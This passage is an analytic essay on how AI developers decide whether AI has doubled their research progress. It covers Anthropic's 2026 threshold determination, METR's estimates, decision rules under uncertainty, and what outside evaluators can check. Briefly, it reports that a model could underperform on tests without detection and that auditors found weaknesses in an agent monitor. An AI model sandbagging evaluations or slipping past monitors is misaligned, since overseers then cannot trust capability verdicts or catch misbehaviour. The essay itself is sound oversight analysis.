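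In the basic model, AI causes half of a doubling in progress if it makes researchers 4 times as productive, and about a fifth if it makes them twice as productive. A company would therefore have to show that its uplift was well below 4x to deny that AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic would find that hard to show while its staff were reporting 12x, even though these reports tend to be too high. The causal condition will nearly always hold once progress has doubled at a company that uses AI this heavily.

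The policy also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. The kind of contribution AI has made matters more here than its share. For example, AI could clearly be responsible for a burst of improvement in one part of training that doubles progress for a year and then fades.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI must contribute to research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their calibration, each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index requires roughly 15% more effective compute, and research effort has to rise by about as much to keep up the pace. Each point therefore has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain per point has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents, and say it has been rising.

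Falling short of 15% means that AI's contribution was not yet enough by itself to keep progress accelerating. That could still happen, because companies are also adding chips and staff. The 9% is also a very rough estimate, and it may be too high because it relies on reported uplift among engineers.

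## Deciding whether the threshold has been reached

Anthropic decided in August 2026 that it had not met its automation threshold, and in November that it had. The measured pace of its progress had changed less than the change in its decision would suggest. METR calculated that a figure in Anthropic's private August report implied progress 1.97 times as fast as the baseline, when the threshold was 2. METR's own estimate in November was 1.9. Someone has to decide how sure to be, which analysis to trust and how to word the answer before an estimate like this can become a yes or a no, and the policies leave most of these decisions to the developer.

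### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August Risk Report, published on 14 August, covers the models the company had by 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), staff were using Model 2 heavily, and researchers had it write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less confident of this than before, because its best internal benchmarks were not keeping up well with the models.

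The private version of the report that Anthropic gave METR was less reassuring. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR worked out the 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

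Nobody can measure progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which effective compute grows 9x in a normal year. An acceleration of 2 would then mean growth of 81x in a year, and 1.97 would mean about 76x. "Less than a factor of 2" is also true of 1.2, so a reader could easily have concluded that Anthropic was far from the threshold.

METR judged that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Someone who put the chance at 30% could agree with both statements. The two organisations therefore disagreed less about the facts than about how to describe them, since METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

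Anthropic had also largely accepted that AI was a cause. It was fairly confident that the 2025 speedup had other causes, but believed its models had been "a key factor" in sustaining the faster trend. The policy requires only that AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling. Unless Anthropic doubted that progress would speed up further, its August verdict depended on the difference between "just below 2" and 2.

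### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low because it judged that the model remained well below the company's human researchers and engineers and that its effect on the pace of research was in line with current trends. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x later that month in the card for Claude Opus 5.5. The card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7x, and METR then estimated 1.9x.

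Those three figures are not evidence that the acceleration grew month by month. "At least 1.5" is a lower bound, so it is consistent with the private estimate of nearly 2 from August. The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding unreleased models to the analysis.

Anthropic's position changed faster in the documents for its share offering. In the original filing on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

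Under the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubled rate of progress, so if it expects the doubling soon, it has already met the threshold. This makes "may imminently meet" an odd phrase. It can only mean that Anthropic did not yet expect a doubling but thought it might soon come to expect one. The policy does not specify how confident Anthropic has to be before a possibility counts as an expectation.

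Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold, based on the policy and the public version of METR's assessment, which had come out the day before. Her summary of the policy omits the condition that still greater acceleration must seem likely, but she would presumably consider it met, since she expects better models to speed up researchers more and more. Her conclusion is reasonable if "about twice" is enough, but not if 1.9 is read strictly as less than twice.

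Four days later, in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic gave the same answer but based it on expected future models and the company's overall pace, not on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so investors seem to have been the first to learn of the safety decision.

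There is a good argument for basing the decision on a forecast. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind the tested models is months old, and the company may already be using their successors. If it waited for the doubling to appear in its data, its safeguards would arrive late.

This leaves outsiders with even less to check. They can dispute the 1.9 figure because METR published the range of results from other methods. But Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not describe them because of Anthropic's redactions.

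The day before the amendment, Anthropic had judged that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, titled his discussion of that judgment in the system card "We Are Being Gaslit Here". Anthropic's two statements are compatible, but a judgment that one model does not meet the threshold means little to the public if the company has decided that its research as a whole does. Anthropic wrote in the card that it would soon publish more about overall trends in acceleration.

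Anthropic also told investors that it was still assessing the data and working out the implications of the determination. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic would pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He also wrote that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The policy does not require a company that has crossed the threshold to take either step. The 14-day wait affects automated research more directly, because it delays the point at which a new model can help build the next one.

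### One estimate, different verdicts

If an evaluator accepts METR's main estimate of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), whether she concludes that Anthropic has doubled its rate of progress depends on her decision rule. The last column of the table gives the central estimate at which the verdict under each rule would change, assuming the interval scaled with the estimate.

| She treats the threshold as reached if | Verdict | Verdict changes at |
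|---|---|---|
| The whole interval is above 2 | Not reached | 2.5 |
| The best estimate is at least 2 | Not reached | 2 |
| The chance of a doubling is above 25% | Reached | 1.75 |
| The upper end of the interval is at least 2 | Reached | 1.4 |
| She cannot rule out a doubling | Reached | No fixed point |
| The best estimate is at least 1.5 (an earlier warning level) | Warning level reached | 1.5 |

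If the estimate rose by 0.1 a month, a company that acted when the upper end of the interval passed 2 would do so about a year before one that waited for the whole interval to pass 2. The gap would probably be smaller, since results from further models would narrow the interval.

Using the best estimate does not favor either answer. But it puts 1.97 and 2.03 on opposite sides of the threshold, although no evaluator can tell them apart, and it ignores how uncertain the estimate is. It also gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the method. METR's reasonable alternative methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company that wanted a particular answer could probably find a defensible analysis that gave it.

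A rule based on probability uses more of the evidence. If 1.9 is the middle value and the interval describes how likely other values are, the chance that progress has at least doubled is about 40%. Let *p* be that chance, *M* the harm from missing a real crossing and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Acting is then better than waiting if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

With *p* at 40%, the evaluator should act if a miss would be more than 1.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. METR's interval covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores. METR's overall judgement of "about 2" puts the chance closer to even, in which case she should act if a miss would be at all worse than a false alarm. But nobody has measured *M* or *F*, and a company that dislikes the answer can adjust them.

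The upper end of the interval and the rule-out standard give the same verdict here, but they would give different verdicts if the estimate were 1.35. The interval would then end just below 2, so an evaluator using its upper end would conclude that progress had not doubled. Under the rule-out standard, she still could not rule out a doubling. METR's highest alternative result was about 1.5 times its main one, and a similar change of method would raise 1.35 to about 2.06. The rule-out standard protects best against choosing a convenient method, but it may give a yes almost permanently, because saturated tests rule out less and less, and nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI.

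Anthropic wrote in its private report that exceeding a factor of 2 was plausible. Under the rule-out standard, it would therefore have had to treat the threshold as met for its models of 15 July, 118 days before its actual determination. At about twice the normal pace, the company would have made more than seven months of ordinary progress in that time.

An earlier warning level makes errors at the main threshold less harmful. A company with a warning level of 1.5 would have reached it by late September on Anthropic's published figure, and could have prepared for the main threshold before the difference between 1.9 and 2 mattered. METR describes Anthropic's existing threshold as an early warning, and agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low even if they had crossed it. On that view, it is tolerable to recognize a few months late that the figure has reached 2. But if faster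 research speeds up further research, the time between the warning and the danger may be short. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year.

Developers have reasons not to commit to one of these rules. An index can saturate and, as Anthropic has argued, tests chosen in advance can overlook new risks. Anthropic used its freedom to decide, based on a forecast, that the threshold had been reached before its public data required that conclusion. It could use the same freedom to delay such a decision, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the delay from honest uncertainty.

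### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In July, OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but that none of them reached High in self-improvement. A company can treat a model as High without being sure that it is, so the two statements may reflect different burdens of proof. OpenAI did act without proof in August, when it restricted its Astra model after preliminary signs of critical cyberattack abilities.

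The evidence on self-improvement came from research-engineering tests, which showed that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than its predecessor. The tests did not measure whether the model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a good mid-career engineer would have in 2024, which is the threshold for High.

Outsiders tested Sol on this kind of work. The UK's AISI gave it machine-learning tasks, and METR judged in June that it could not fully automate AI R&D and was therefore below Critical. But a model can be far below Critical and still be at High. Outsiders can't check the High verdict just by testing the model, because they would need to know how OpenAI's staff worked in 2024 and how much they gained from Sol.

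Verdicts that rest on low scores have since become harder to trust, because OpenAI found in adversarial tests that GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, could underperform without being detected. In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in self-improvement, about four months after publishing the lower rating for Sol. The High threshold has no number, so outsiders cannot tell how close Sol was to it in July, or how much of the change came from better models and how much from a different judgement. Anthropic's threshold is also vague, but it includes a number, so METR could object that 1.97 is roughly 2.

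Google DeepMind found in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly. This implies that it had not reached its acceleration level, which requires AI progress to be substantially faster than in the past. However, "not significantly" may only mean that the company could not detect a speedup. If its index were as noisy as Anthropic's, a central estimate of no acceleration would come with an interval from about 0.8 to 1.5 times the normal rate. At the upper end, progress would be 50% faster than normal, and Google DeepMind has not specified whether that would count as substantial.

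### What a developer gains from each answer

Announcing that it has crossed a threshold brings a developer extra duties and attention from regulators, so it may delay the announcement for as long as possible. But Anthropic also had reasons to conclude that it had crossed one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's October filing as making "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, its core business plan. By his account, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. An investor who believes that would welcome news that the loop had begun to speed up research.

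American law also makes companies liable for misleading the buyers of their shares, so Anthropic had reason to be more forthcoming in a prospectus than in a risk report. Answering yes also supported the position Amodei had taken publicly in September, when he called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

These interests do not show that either verdict was insincere. The November determination came nearly four months after the July coverage date, so Anthropic had more evidence by then. But the people who decide are among those with the most at stake, which is a strong reason to want someone else to examine the evidence. Amodei and Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer, are both co-founders, and Mowshowitz expects the founders to control the company indefinitely through a special class of share.

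### What outside evaluators can check

METR has had very different amounts of access when examining Anthropic's models. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and received a little additional information from Anthropic. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results looked roughly on trend. The model had also made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task.

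For the September release, METR (2026) had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one Anthropic employee, and ten working days of access to the model, including its visible reasoning. METR concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers but probably could not fully automate AI R&D. Anthropic published that conclusion on 9 November, but METR had made its observations on 23 September, before finishing its longer investigation.

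All three evaluations address substitution, while Anthropic's November determination was about acceleration. Even a perfect test of Mythos 5.2 could not have shown that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled, because measuring that rate requires data on many models over time, including unreleased ones. METR could estimate the acceleration only because its staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data.

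Evaluators with that kind of access can find out how a company arrived at its figures. METR learned that the 12x uplift reported by Anthropic's staff came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions, and treated the figure as very loose evidence. METR could also compare Anthropic's public wording with the company's private estimate, which no outsider could have done without such access.

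Access to one part of a company does not help with questions about another. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its agents. Those findings help in judging whether OpenAI could catch a misbehaving agent, but not whether its models deserve a High rating for self-improvement.

The developer's control over what evaluators publish has also varied. Anthropic could review and edit the text of METR's summaries for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, though METR approved the final versions. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, but did neither.

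For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to METR's findings. This time Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, probably because METR had seen far more that was worth keeping secret. Deeper access made METR's judgement better informed but harder for readers to check, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on that judgement "much more than would be ideal".

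In October, three weeks before METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had also given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It compared the staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is only partly apt, because a bank regulator can demand records and order a bank to change its behaviour, while METR can only ask for records and publish what it concludes.

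Outside review also takes time. METR's verdict on the models of 15 July appeared on 5 November, four days before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. When a company moves this fast, a careful review will often cover models the company has already replaced.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is that the details could help other developers go faster. This is a serious safety argument as well as a commercial one, since publishing details that helped every developer speed up its research would worsen the problem the threshold is meant to detect. The argument is strongest for training methods and intermediate measurements, which a competitor could act on, and weaker for only a forecast of how fast progress will be, although even that might convince rivals that an approach was worth copying.

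A government could see the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress obtain METR's full report and whatever else Anthropic and Amodei know, and endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena the company. Legislators would need technical staff to interpret the material, since METR's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. They would also have to keep it from leaking to Anthropic's competitors. But they could compel Anthropic to hand over records it might withhold from METR, and could act on what they found.
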